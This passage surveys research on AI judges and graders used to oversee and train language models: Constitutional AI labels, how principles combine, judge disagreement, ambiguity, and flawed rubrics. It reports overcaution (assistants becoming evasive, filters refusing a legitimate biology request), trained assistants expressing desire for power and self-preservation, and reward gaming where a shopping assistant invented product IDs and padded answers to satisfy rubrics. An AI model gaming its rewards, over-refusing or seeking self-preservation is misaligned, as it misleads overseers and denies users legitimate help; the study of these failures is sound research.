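Each label starts with a prompt, usually one meant to provoke a harmful answer, and two responses from the assistant. A program picks one of the 16 principles at random and shows it to a judge with the conversation and the responses, marked A and B. The judge then continues the words "The answer is". Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.20, with the rest on other words. The researchers rescale these to 0.75 and 0.25, and the label records a 75% preference for A.

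Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 labels in this way and added 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness. They trained a preference model on the combined data to score single responses, then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to earn high scores. The preference model is given only conversations and labels, so at this stage the principles can influence the assistant only through the judge's labels.

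In one variant, the judge reasoned before choosing. On 438 test comparisons, reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate, and averaging the probabilities from five separate rationales helped a little more. But the reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the judge's probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1. Other researchers later measured this sharpening in judges. Here it led assistants to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly. Bai and colleagues settled on 40% to 60%, which worked better still.

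The effect of this limit follows from the way a preference model usually turns two scores into a probability:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The scores s_A and s_B must differ by 3.9 to match a label of 0.98, but by only 0.4 to match a label of 0.60. The limit therefore keeps the direction of a verdict but removes most of its strength. Wrong labels do less damage, but blatant and marginal cases now get similar labels.

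Before the principles were used for grading, the assistant used them to criticise its own responses, which it then rewrote. Writing the criticism first led to less harmful revisions than rewriting directly for small models, but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses even though the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, so a better result is weak evidence that the reasons behind it were right.

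### Broad and narrow principles

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how detailed a constitution needs to be. One constitution had four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power. The other had only one question, what was best for humanity, worded nine ways. In the cleanest comparison, a judge labeled the same pairs of responses using each constitution.

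The preference model built from the narrow principles was slightly better at recognising the traits those principles named. The model built from the broad principles did worst on claims to a personal identity, where it preferred the harmless response nearly 60% of the time. But it did better than the narrow-principles model on 500 comparisons of ordinary harmfulness, which neither constitution specifically targeted.

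The broad principles were effective against the traits when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, but not when it had 52 billion. The experiment didn't test whether only a very large judge can interpret a broad principle, because the judge that read the principles was the same size throughout. Only the size of the preference model, which learned from the judge's labels, varied. Preference models trained with the narrow principles also improved sharply between those two sizes.

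Kundu and colleagues saw a "potentially huge problem" in letting an AI system decide what "good for humanity" means. Its interpretation will depend on its training text, which reflects a particular culture, language and period. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal reading of these methods, adds that developers may find it hard to detect such a bias before they release the model.

### Discoverer, annotator and executor

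Drawing one principle at random for each label avoids conflict within that label, but the principles still conflict across the thousands of labels used to train the preference model. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) examined how principles combine by starting with people's existing choices between pairs of responses and looking for principles that would reproduce them.

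They divide the work into three roles. A discoverer model reads some of the human choices and proposes principles to explain them. An annotator applies each principle separately to each pair and votes "A", "B" or "not applicable". An executor produces the final verdict. It can be a judge that reads the whole list of principles, or a fixed rule that combines the annotator's votes.

An invented example shows how much the executor matters. Response A to the server question gives the command that stops the process. Response B asks whether the user has permission to manage the server and suggests contacting its administrator. The constitution has three principles: be as helpful as possible, act with caution, and respect other people's property. The annotator votes for A on helpfulness and for B on caution and respect for property.

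| Executor | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | B, by two votes to one |
| Priority rule with helpfulness first | A |
| One principle drawn at random | B in two draws out of three |
| Judge that reads all three principles | depends on the judge |

The right verdict depends on facts the constitution doesn't contain. Suppose that, on past pairs, the helpfulness principle favored the response people preferred 70% of the time, caution 60% and property 55%. If their errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the principle's accuracy. Response A then gets 0.85 and response B gets 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61, so the priority rule is right. If caution and property were each 65% accurate, B would get 1.24 and the majority would be right.

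The two votes for B may not be independent, either. Both come from the same worry about permission, so a majority vote counts that worry twice. Real constitutions contain similar overlaps. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to choose principles, used a statistical method to reduce 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15. Four of those 15 still concern cultural sensitivity, so a simple vote would count that topic four times.

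### The same principles under different executors

Clifford and colleagues tested five executors on three collections of human choices between chatbot responses. They used each of six models as both discoverer and annotator, which gave 18 combinations of model and collection. Each constitution had 30 principles. The table gives the average percentage of new pairs on which each executor chose the response people had preferred.

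| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the whole list | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Combination of many decision trees | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| Single decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Random guesses would agree on half, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.47. On the other 26.6% of pairs, either the judge or the vote must be right. The judge was 3.8 points more accurate overall, so it was right on 15.2% of all pairs and the vote on 11.4%. The judge, whose way of weighing the principles is unwritten, was therefore right in 57% of the disagreements.

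To refine the principles, the researchers discarded those that rarely applied or were often wrong. They showed a model where the mediocre ones had succeeded and failed, and had it rewrite them. One original principle favoured the response with "more specific hashtags", while a refined one favoured concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". An exception like this resolves a conflict within the principle, so the executor has less to decide.

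Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4% with the refined principles. The vote's accuracy rose by about four points and the judge's by only one. By the same calculation as before, the judge was now right in about 52% of the cases where the two disagreed. Its discretion now hardly improved accuracy, though it still changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. A developer with well-written principles could use a simple vote instead, lose little accuracy, and know exactly how the principles combine.

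The single decision tree did worst, although it is also easy to inspect. A tree checks one principle at a time and branches on that principle's vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number *d* of principles. For 31 principles, that is 32,768 end points, while a priority rule needs only 2*d* + 1, or 63. A tree small enough for people to read will therefore tend towards a priority rule, even where counting votes would work better.

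Two different constitutions can also predict human choices about equally well. On the PRISM dataset, a judge matched human choices on 65.7% of pairs when using principles that DeepSeek v3.1 discovered, and on 66.0% when using GPT-4o mini's. DeepSeek's principles favoured responses that considered relationships and understood the user's concern, while GPT-4o mini's favoured practical advice and invitations to say more. At least one list, and perhaps both, must be a poor explanation of people's choices. Like a plausible rationale, a constitution can lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason.

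### One text and many readings

The annotator models also disagreed before any executor was involved. When two of them judged the same pair of responses by the same original principle, they agreed on whether the principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both thought it applied, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. A single model repeated its own earlier vote 80.5% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for agreement between models, but the detailed results show that this figure is for the refined principles. Refinement therefore barely changed how often the models voted for the same response.

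Weak models account for much of the disagreement. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78% to 80% of votes, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. Every pair that included GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model, agreed on only 65% to 67%.

Longer documents don't remove the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three strong judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document on how its models should behave. The judges reasoned about possible violations and then decided whether each of 5,000 responses complied. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% of the responses non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

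In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. o3 found this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The judges disagreed about whether an omission can violate the document's standard of factual accuracy. In another case, about how banks assess loans, Claude accepted the response, while o3 rejected it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Each judge can give a sensible rationale, and reading both doesn't settle which one applied the document correctly.

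The rule for combining the judges' verdicts mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts on which all five of the OpenAI models they tested gave a faulty response. Among the prompts that divided those models most, this happened on 9.7% when a majority of judges had to find fault with each response, and on 49.4% when one judge was enough. These numbers are high partly because the researchers wrote the prompts to force a choice between two values, which ordinary requests seldom do.

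*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* attempts to measure how much freedom annotators have when they apply principles. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a philosophical essay on interpretation, the study found that the practical ranking of principles varies between datasets and annotators. If annotators repeatedly choose the more helpful response over the more cautious one, helpfulness has priority in that dataset, even if no document gives it priority.

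*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries to make disputed rules less open to interpretation by rewording them. Five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations, compared with about 94% if each model had decided by coin toss.

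Some of this disagreement probably comes from the adaptation. Anthropic's original principles asked which of two responses was better, while the adapted rules set absolute requirements. A judge may be able to tell which of two replies shows more concern for humanity, but it is hard to decide whether a soup recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The measure also treats a four-to-one split the same as a three-to-two split.

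Telling all five models to interpret a rule the same way, for instance narrowly or broadly, usually reduced the disagreement. He and colleagues also searched for better wordings of five disputed rules. They had a single model apply each rule under twelve different instructions for interpreting it. Rewording a rule about minimising threats to humanity cut the average entropy of the twelve verdicts from 0.413 to 0.033. That drop is equivalent to going from one dissenting verdict in every conversation to one in about 8% of conversations.

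Verdicts can also converge because a rule has become easier to satisfy. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version only forbids them to "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe doesn't mention torture, so under a literal reading it violates the original rule and complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a grader could reach opposite verdicts under the two versions on many harmless conversations.

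### Open terms and hidden choices

Disagreement between judges at least reveals that a principle is unclear. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry more about choices that nobody notices. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, they use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, which bypasses the people who would normally argue about its meaning. Definitions help a judge choose between meanings, but they help much less with borderline cases. For example, "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A developer can specify emotional harm, but the judge still has to decide how much distress is enough.

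One example is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. It uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which people interpret differently depending on their political tradition. A judge has to choose one interpretation before it can give a score. If it then writes that a response "dismisses a legitimate viewpoint", the rationale rests on the judge's own idea of legitimacy, but a reader who checked it against the rubric would find nothing wrong.

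Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when institutions such as courts settle unclear terms, they have identifiable decision-makers, give their reasons in public and allow appeals. A model can apply its interpretation on a huge scale without any of these safeguards. The group therefore objects to He and colleagues' method of rewording rules until AI judges agree. If the judges disagree about what benefits humanity because reasonable people do, a wording that produces agreement hides a moral choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be more troubled still if every judge agreed from the start, because one interpretation would then look like the only possible one.

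This argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often judges make such choices or how much harm results. It applies more strongly to a bias score, which people may read as a measurement, than to a filter, which has to allow or block every text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often pick one meaning to be useful. They also describe a safeguard in which a model judges each item under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the item goes to the people responsible for the policy. This won't catch every hidden choice, since a judge that interprets all the paraphrases the same way will appear certain.

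### Developers' experience with written policies

OpenAI has used narrow rules instead of broad principles to reward safe behaviour in training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a language model grades responses against a collection of rules about desired and undesired behaviour, for example that refusals should not be judgmental. The method achieved an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

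Mu and colleagues note that human annotators without precise instructions can produce data that make a model too cautious or judgmental. The comparison may therefore reflect the difference between clear rules and unclear instructions as much as the difference between a model and human annotators. The scores also measure the trained models' behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately the grader applied each rule.

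With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can change the written policy without retraining the model. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate. Labels can show how to classify cases that the policy's wording leaves open. Similarly, GPT 5.4 learned more about promises from classified examples than from the economists' codebook.

Anthropic combines written rules and labels in its constitutional classifiers, filters that guard some of its models. A language model generates examples of permitted and forbidden content from a written constitution, and the filters learn from those examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute Claude 4 Opus's frequent refusals on biological topics to these filters. In one case, a user made a legitimate request for a study plan in synthetic biology and was refused. Because the researchers searched for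 prompts on which models disagreed, such cases can't show how often the filters make this mistake.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude gives reasons for its rules, mainly to guide Claude's own conduct. An assistant constantly meets situations that its rules don't mention, and knowing the purpose of a rule can help it respond sensibly. A grader has the narrower job of applying the same standard to every item.

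Suppose a policy forbids helping anyone injure people and explains that the aim is to prevent suffering. The explanation might lead an assistant to answer a distressed user more gently, but it might also lead a grader to flag a question about having a sick dog put down, which the rule doesn't forbid. The grader would be applying the much broader purpose instead of the fairly clear rule.

Evidence that reasons improve an assistant's behaviour would therefore not show that they improve a grader. The closest test so far comes from Çelebi and Penczynski, whose longer codebooks included reasons for the rules and left GPT 5.4 about as accurate as before. One document can still guide both an assistant and a grader, as in Constitutional AI, where the same principles guided the assistant's revisions and the judge's labels. A developer using one document for both could keep the reasons in the assistant's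 copy and test the grader with and without them.

### Unforeseen items and changes of policy

The best argument for principles is that they can apply to items nobody thought to label. Kundu and colleagues found that an assistant trained with the earlier constitution, which mainly covered conventional harms, still expressed some desire for power and self-preservation. Assistants trained with the broad principles consistently claimed to have no interest in either. Although the preference model used to train them was itself trained on prompts about AI traits such as seeking power, it recognised ordinary harmfulness better than a model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

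The constitution's broad principles could cover harms that its writers hadn't listed. But training with these principles alone rewarded refusals too much, and the assistant became evasive and less helpful as training went on. Adding human judgements about helpfulness prevented this.

Principles are also easier to change than labels. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers chose the less harmful response, which was often the more evasive one. The company later decided that an assistant should explain its objections instead of evading the question. But the old labels remained in the training data for its comparison models, and Bai and colleagues think those labels continued to reward evasiveness. When assistants trained with the constitution became too harsh or accusatory, the researchers could rewrite the principles to discourage this and have the judge produce new labels. The responses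 seemed to improve, though the paper reports only an impression and no measurements.

A list of 16 principles is also easier for people to understand than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. But as the rule about torture shows, a small change of wording can alter far more verdicts than its author expects. Before adopting a new version, a developer could run the old and new wordings on the same few hundred items and have people label only the ones whose verdict changes. That takes far fewer labels than training a new classifier.

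## How rubrics make graders worse

Specific yes/no criteria leave a judge less to interpret than the broad principles of a constitution. But whoever writes the criteria decides what the judge will look for, and a judge that carefully follows a bad list can do worse than one with no list. People wrote the criteria that brought GPT-4o's scores closer to human ones on BIGGEN-Bench. Experts can't write a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts, so developers now often have a language model write them.

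### Criteria written from the prompt alone

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics, that a poor rubric can be worse than none. Their main figures for this come from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which judges picked the better of two answers. The test used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and about 10,200 pairs from PPE, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

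| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Refined | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, both judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing when they used these criteria, perhaps partly because of ties. The judge added up the criteria each answer met and preferred an answer only if its total was higher. If ties counted as errors, ties on 23% of pairs would lower GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to about 43%, even if it judged the other pairs as accurately as before.

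General criteria make ties likely. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can both "explain each step clearly" even when only one is right. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found many such ties on medical questions, because judges marked coarse criteria as met by both good and bad answers.

Showing the rubric writer eight sample answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench well above its accuracy without a rubric. Four of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the criteria may have contained some correct answers, which the judge could then use. In the other three comparisons, these rubrics were slightly worse than using no rubric.

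The refined rubrics did better than no rubric in all four. Shen and colleagues split any criterion that more than two of the eight samples met into narrower ones. They discarded criteria that favoured a weak model's answers over GPT-4o's, removed near-duplicates, and gave less weight to criteria that tended to agree with one another. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

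The weighting matters because overlapping criteria repeat one another's mistakes. If *m* criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then under the paper's error bound they are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, four criteria are worth 1.6 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.9. A long checklist can therefore look much more thorough than a short one and contain hardly any more information.

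### What generated criteria leave out

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared generated rubrics with human ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, and experts wrote between two and ten yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing either answer. Seven judges then chose the better answer in each pair. Their average accuracy was 50% with no rubric, 56% with a rubric they had generated from the prompt, and 83% with the experts' rubric.

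The paper and the survey report the advantage of human rubrics as 27%, meaning percentage points. The advantage ranged from 22 to 28 points and averaged about 26. The relative improvement would be 47%.

Generated rubrics helped all seven judges here, by 1.6 to 19 points, even though they did such damage in the previous experiment. The choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning had hidden faults. Almost any checklist could help a judge look past good formatting, but a checklist of general qualities won't show which of two calculations is correct. Because the pairs were chosen this way, human rubrics may also have a smaller advantage on ordinary pairs.

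One prompt asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to the format used by the database system MongoDB, and "to handle all the cases". No short program can do that. The experts' rubric required the answer to admit this and to state which cases it covered. The generated rubric required a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that explained the problem and offered a partial solution.

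Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated criteria checked the arithmetic, so an answer that made up a 3% rate passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

Across five ways of generating rubrics, the models reproduced only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the experts'. Extra computation didn't help; GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 75.4% with two randomly chosen expert criteria, but 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

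The gap was widest on safety, although only about 80 of the pairs concerned it. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the right answer in 34% of these pairs without a rubric, 31% with its own rubric and 95% with the experts' rubric, which specified when to refuse. A model writing criteria for a dangerous request may list what a thorough answer would contain but leave out whether the request should be refused.

Even with the experts' rubrics, most judges were wrong on about 15% of pairs. In one case the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that an answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

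### Verdicts predictable from the criterion

The wording of a criterion shouldn't determine whether a particular answer meets it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the wording predicts a judge's verdicts. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, applied physicians' criteria from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, to answers from four models. A classifier trained to predict the verdicts from the criteria alone had a balanced accuracy between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

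Even a perfect judge could be this predictable. Suppose half of the criteria require politeness, which 95% of answers show, and the other half require an exact dose, which 10% of answers give. A classifier that always predicts "met" for politeness and "not met" for the dose would match the judge's verdicts 92.5% of the time.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore also changed the answers. For each of 493 criteria, they had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed in the right direction for 38% of the pairs, in the wrong direction for 18%, and stayed the same for 44%. Coin flips would average 25%, 25% and 50%. About 60% of the judge's individual verdicts were correct.

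When the researchers kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion, the judge's verdict reversed in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. For the first model's answers, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet in 82% of cases. Some of those verdicts may be correct, since an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin".

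Much of this insensitivity is probably due to the judge's size. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on single criteria in research and programming tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged about 90% balanced accuracy, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% in the one set of results that lists it. Even with a better judge, a criterion that nearly all answers meet can't help rank them, because it adds the same point to nearly every score.

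### Criteria that affect one another

A judge can check criteria one at a time or go through the whole list in a single reply, which takes less compute. In a single reply, the judge's comments on the first criterion are in its context when it assesses the second, so they can influence the second verdict just as a rationale can.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B changed 11% of its verdicts on HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per answer, when it judged the criteria together instead of separately. Only 36% of answers kept the same verdict on every criterion. Random variation can't explain these changes, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

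Qwen3-14B graded an answer about business ethics that cited no source. It gave the answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when it judged that criterion alone, but 2 when it judged three criteria together. The answer's comprehension score rose from 3 to 4. These differences don't show which scores were right. Measured against GPT-4.1's verdicts, the two larger Qwen judges did slightly better with separate criteria, but the two smallest did better with the whole list (77% against 73% for Qwen3-8B). Related criteria may sometimes provide useful context.

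*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for grading each criterion separately. GPT-4.1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model both wrote their reasoning before grading. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% with one criterion at a time and 70% with the whole list, and the Qwen model's was 77% and 70%. But the test favoured separate grading, because it kept only criteria on which judges had disagreed when grading whole lists, and it took the correct labels from models that graded one criterion at a time. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of those labels, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than it looks.

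Reasoning also raised accuracy in this test by 7 to 9 points, although it had made no difference for GPT-4o with a complete rubric on BIGGEN-Bench, possibly because disputed criteria require more thought. Judges also gave more similar overall scores when they reasoned about each criterion separately. Three judges' scores for the same set of answers ranged from 62% to 74% with this method, compared with 55% to 80% when they graded whole lists of criteria without reasoning.

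Checking each criterion separately removes the interference but takes one call to the judge per criterion. The interference study instead trained judges to reproduce their own separate verdicts when grading a whole list. On scientific questions, this raised the share of answers with fully consistent scores from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. But the training didn't make the same model more accurate on HealthBench, where its whole-list verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77% to 73%.

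### Rubrics as training rewards

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) used rubrics to reward a model during training. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward depended on which criteria a judge decided it met.

The judges differed greatly in strictness. Compared with human labels for 100 verdicts, DeepSeek V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 and wrongly rejected none, Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted 1 and wrongly rejected 18. Yet when the researchers trained the same model with rewards from Qwen3-235B, Sonnet 4.6 or the much smaller Qwen3-32B, the results differed by less than two points on each of three tests. All three versions did better than the model before training.

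The training method helps explain this, because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A lenient judge might score three answers 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, while a strict one scores them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In both cases, the first answer is 0.2 below average and the third is 0.2 above it. A judge's strictness matters when it removes the differences between scores, because the model learns nothing from a prompt if every answer passes or every answer fails.

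Mistakes in the criteria don't cancel out in this way. Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant with criteria written for each request and measured faults the criteria didn't cover.

| Source of rewards | Helpfulness score | Repeated recommendations | Invented product IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically checkable rewards | 54.8 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Criteria for each request | 69.7 | 13.2% | 29.5% |
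| The same, plus five general criteria | 68.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

The assistant partly satisfied the criteria by repeating products and making up identifiers. Its helpfulness score rose by 15 points, while invented identifiers became more than twice as common. Five general criteria aimed at such faults removed most of the problem with almost no loss of helpfulness. This worked only because somebody had noticed the faults and measured them separately.

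Padding may be another way to satisfy a rubric. When the researchers trained on open-ended questions in their original form, answers grew from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters and hedging more than doubled. Rewards kept rising on the training questions but fell on new ones. The researchers blame the padding for this drop, but length alone can't explain it. When they trained on more specific versions of the questions, answers grew by a similar proportion, from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters, and rewards on new questions rose.

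### Criteria that fit only their examples

In that case the trained model had overfitted to its rewards. A rubric can also overfit when its criteria fit the examples it was written from but misjudge new ones.

Suppose someone writes criteria for the server question after reading two answers. The good one gives the Linux command "kill -9", and the bad one refuses to help. The criterion "gives the command kill -9" separates the two, but it would reject a good answer that explains how to end the process in Windows. The broader criterion "explains how to force the process to stop" would accept both good answers.

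*QUBRIC* describes a similar problem with a request for a web form to edit a user profile. The generated criteria required particular data fields and a specific function name, as if the rubric writer had imagined one solution and described it. For a narrower version of the request, every answer failed three criteria because the models had used a different but valid technique. Clifford and colleagues' principle about "more specific hashtags" also seems to describe a few past choices. These individual cases can't establish how often rubrics overfit.

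To check for overfitting, a developer can write the rubric from some labelled examples, then compare the judge's accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on others. If the judge is right on 90% of the first group and 65% of the second, the criteria are too closely tied to the examples they were written from. If it is right on 65% of both, the criteria are more likely to be vague or to miss something important.

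The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that on JudgmentBench, a test on legal work, scores from rubrics had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true ranking of the answers, while direct comparisons between answers reached 0.91. A direct comparison can take account of qualities that nobody thought to list. The survey also cites a proof that for any finite set of criteria, there is some standard of quality with which its scores have no correlation. That is a weak objection to a rubric for one task, which only has to match the standard for that task.

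### Finding and repairing the faults

A bad rubric misleads a judge in much the same way as a bad rationale. The criteria for the impossible database program were about software libraries, which were related to the request but irrelevant to its main difficulty. The rationale "it asks about killing" had the same flaw for the server question.

A fixed rubric repeats its mistakes, however, which makes them both easier to find and more damaging. If one criterion wrongly rejects 10% of answers, someone who reviews 100 verdicts will see about ten rejections that cite that criterion and can prevent more of them with a single edit, whereas ten bad rationales written without a rubric could give ten different reasons. The mistakes are more damaging because a judge applies a wrong criterion every time, so writing several rationales won't average out the error as it can some of the variation between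 rationales.

Rubrics generated separately for each prompt lose much of this advantage. Their mistakes vary from prompt to prompt, as mistakes in rationales do, so correcting one rubric doesn't fix the others. The developer has to fix the method that generates the rubrics.

A developer can find some faults without human labels by looking for criteria that every answer passes or every answer fails, and by shuffling the list to see which verdicts change. The developer can then delete or split the useless criteria and check those whose verdicts changed separately. Finding an overfitted criterion takes new labelled examples, but rewording it may be enough to repair it.

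A missing criterion is the hardest fault to find, because an answer can pass every check and still be bad. In RubricBench, generating more criteria didn't solve this, and people had to supply the missing ones. In training, the problem can grow as the model learns to exploit the gap. Developers can't see this in the rewards, so they also need to inspect sample answers and track faults the rubric doesn't cover, such as invented product numbers.

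## Testing whether an oversight model needs explanations

A developer has to test a grader on the task it will do to find out whether it needs explanations, because published results disagree too much to settle the question. Even a single model's average can hide differences between tasks. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 13 small judge models mark answers against an official answer, once in at most ten tokens and once after reasoning. Qwen3-4B was right about 88% of the time either way, but reasoning raised its accuracy on Winogrande from 71% to 95%, so it must have lowered it on other tasks. Eight of the 13 judges did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight did better on general tasks with reasoning.

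### Four versions of one grader

The smallest useful test has four versions of the grader, called arms, which all judge the same human-labelled items.

| | Verdict at once | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | A | B |
| Definition with reasons | C | D |

For the server question, arms A and B would get the definition "unsafe if it seeks help to injure a person". Arms C and D would also get the reasons for that definition, for example that the filter exists to prevent violence and that blocking technical questions drives users away.

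A developer can measure a grader's accuracy with no explanations (A), with the grader's own reasoning (B), with written reasons in the prompt (C), and with both (D). Comparing A with B shows what the grader's reasoning adds, and comparing A with C shows what the written reasons add. Comparing D with B and C shows whether those benefits overlap. Suppose accuracy is 84% in A and 87% in each of the others. Either kind of explanation then adds three points, but a grader that has one gains nothing from the other. The developer could choose C, since a few more words in the prompt usually cost less than long reasoning.

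A test that compares a judge's verdicts with and without explanations has to keep everything else the same. In Laddha and colleagues' experiment, the prompt for quick verdicts also told the judge to look only at the final answer. The correct labels depended only on the final answer too, so a reasoning judge that rejected a correct answer because of faulty working would have been marked wrong. This difference in instructions may explain some of the advantage of quick verdicts in mathematics.

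People should label the items before they see any model's verdict. The items should also be unfamiliar. Examples that the developer used to write the definition don't qualify, because the definition may be overfitted to them. Familiar items could also hide the value of the reasons, which should help most with cases the developer didn't foresee. New topics and lookalikes, such as killing a process and killing a person, make a better test.

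### Counting the disagreements

Suppose two arms judge 500 items. Both are right on 390 and both are wrong on 48. The first arm alone is right on 40 and the second alone on 22, so their accuracies are 86.0% and 82.4%.

McNemar's test ignores the 438 items on which the arms succeed or fail together, because those can't show which arm is better. If the arms were equally good, the other 62 items should split about evenly. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the statistic is

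χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 22)² / 62 = 5.2

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 0.5 to 6.7 points, so the first arm is probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same test because it ran all its prompts on the same 164 programming problems. In the developer's case, an unpaired test, which treats the two accuracies as coming from different items, would give p ≈ 0.12, and the developer might miss the difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found, on 40 pairs of models, that a paired test typically needs less than half as many items as an unpaired one.

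Even so, small differences take many items to detect. If two arms disagree on 12% of items, a test needs about 2,350 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points.

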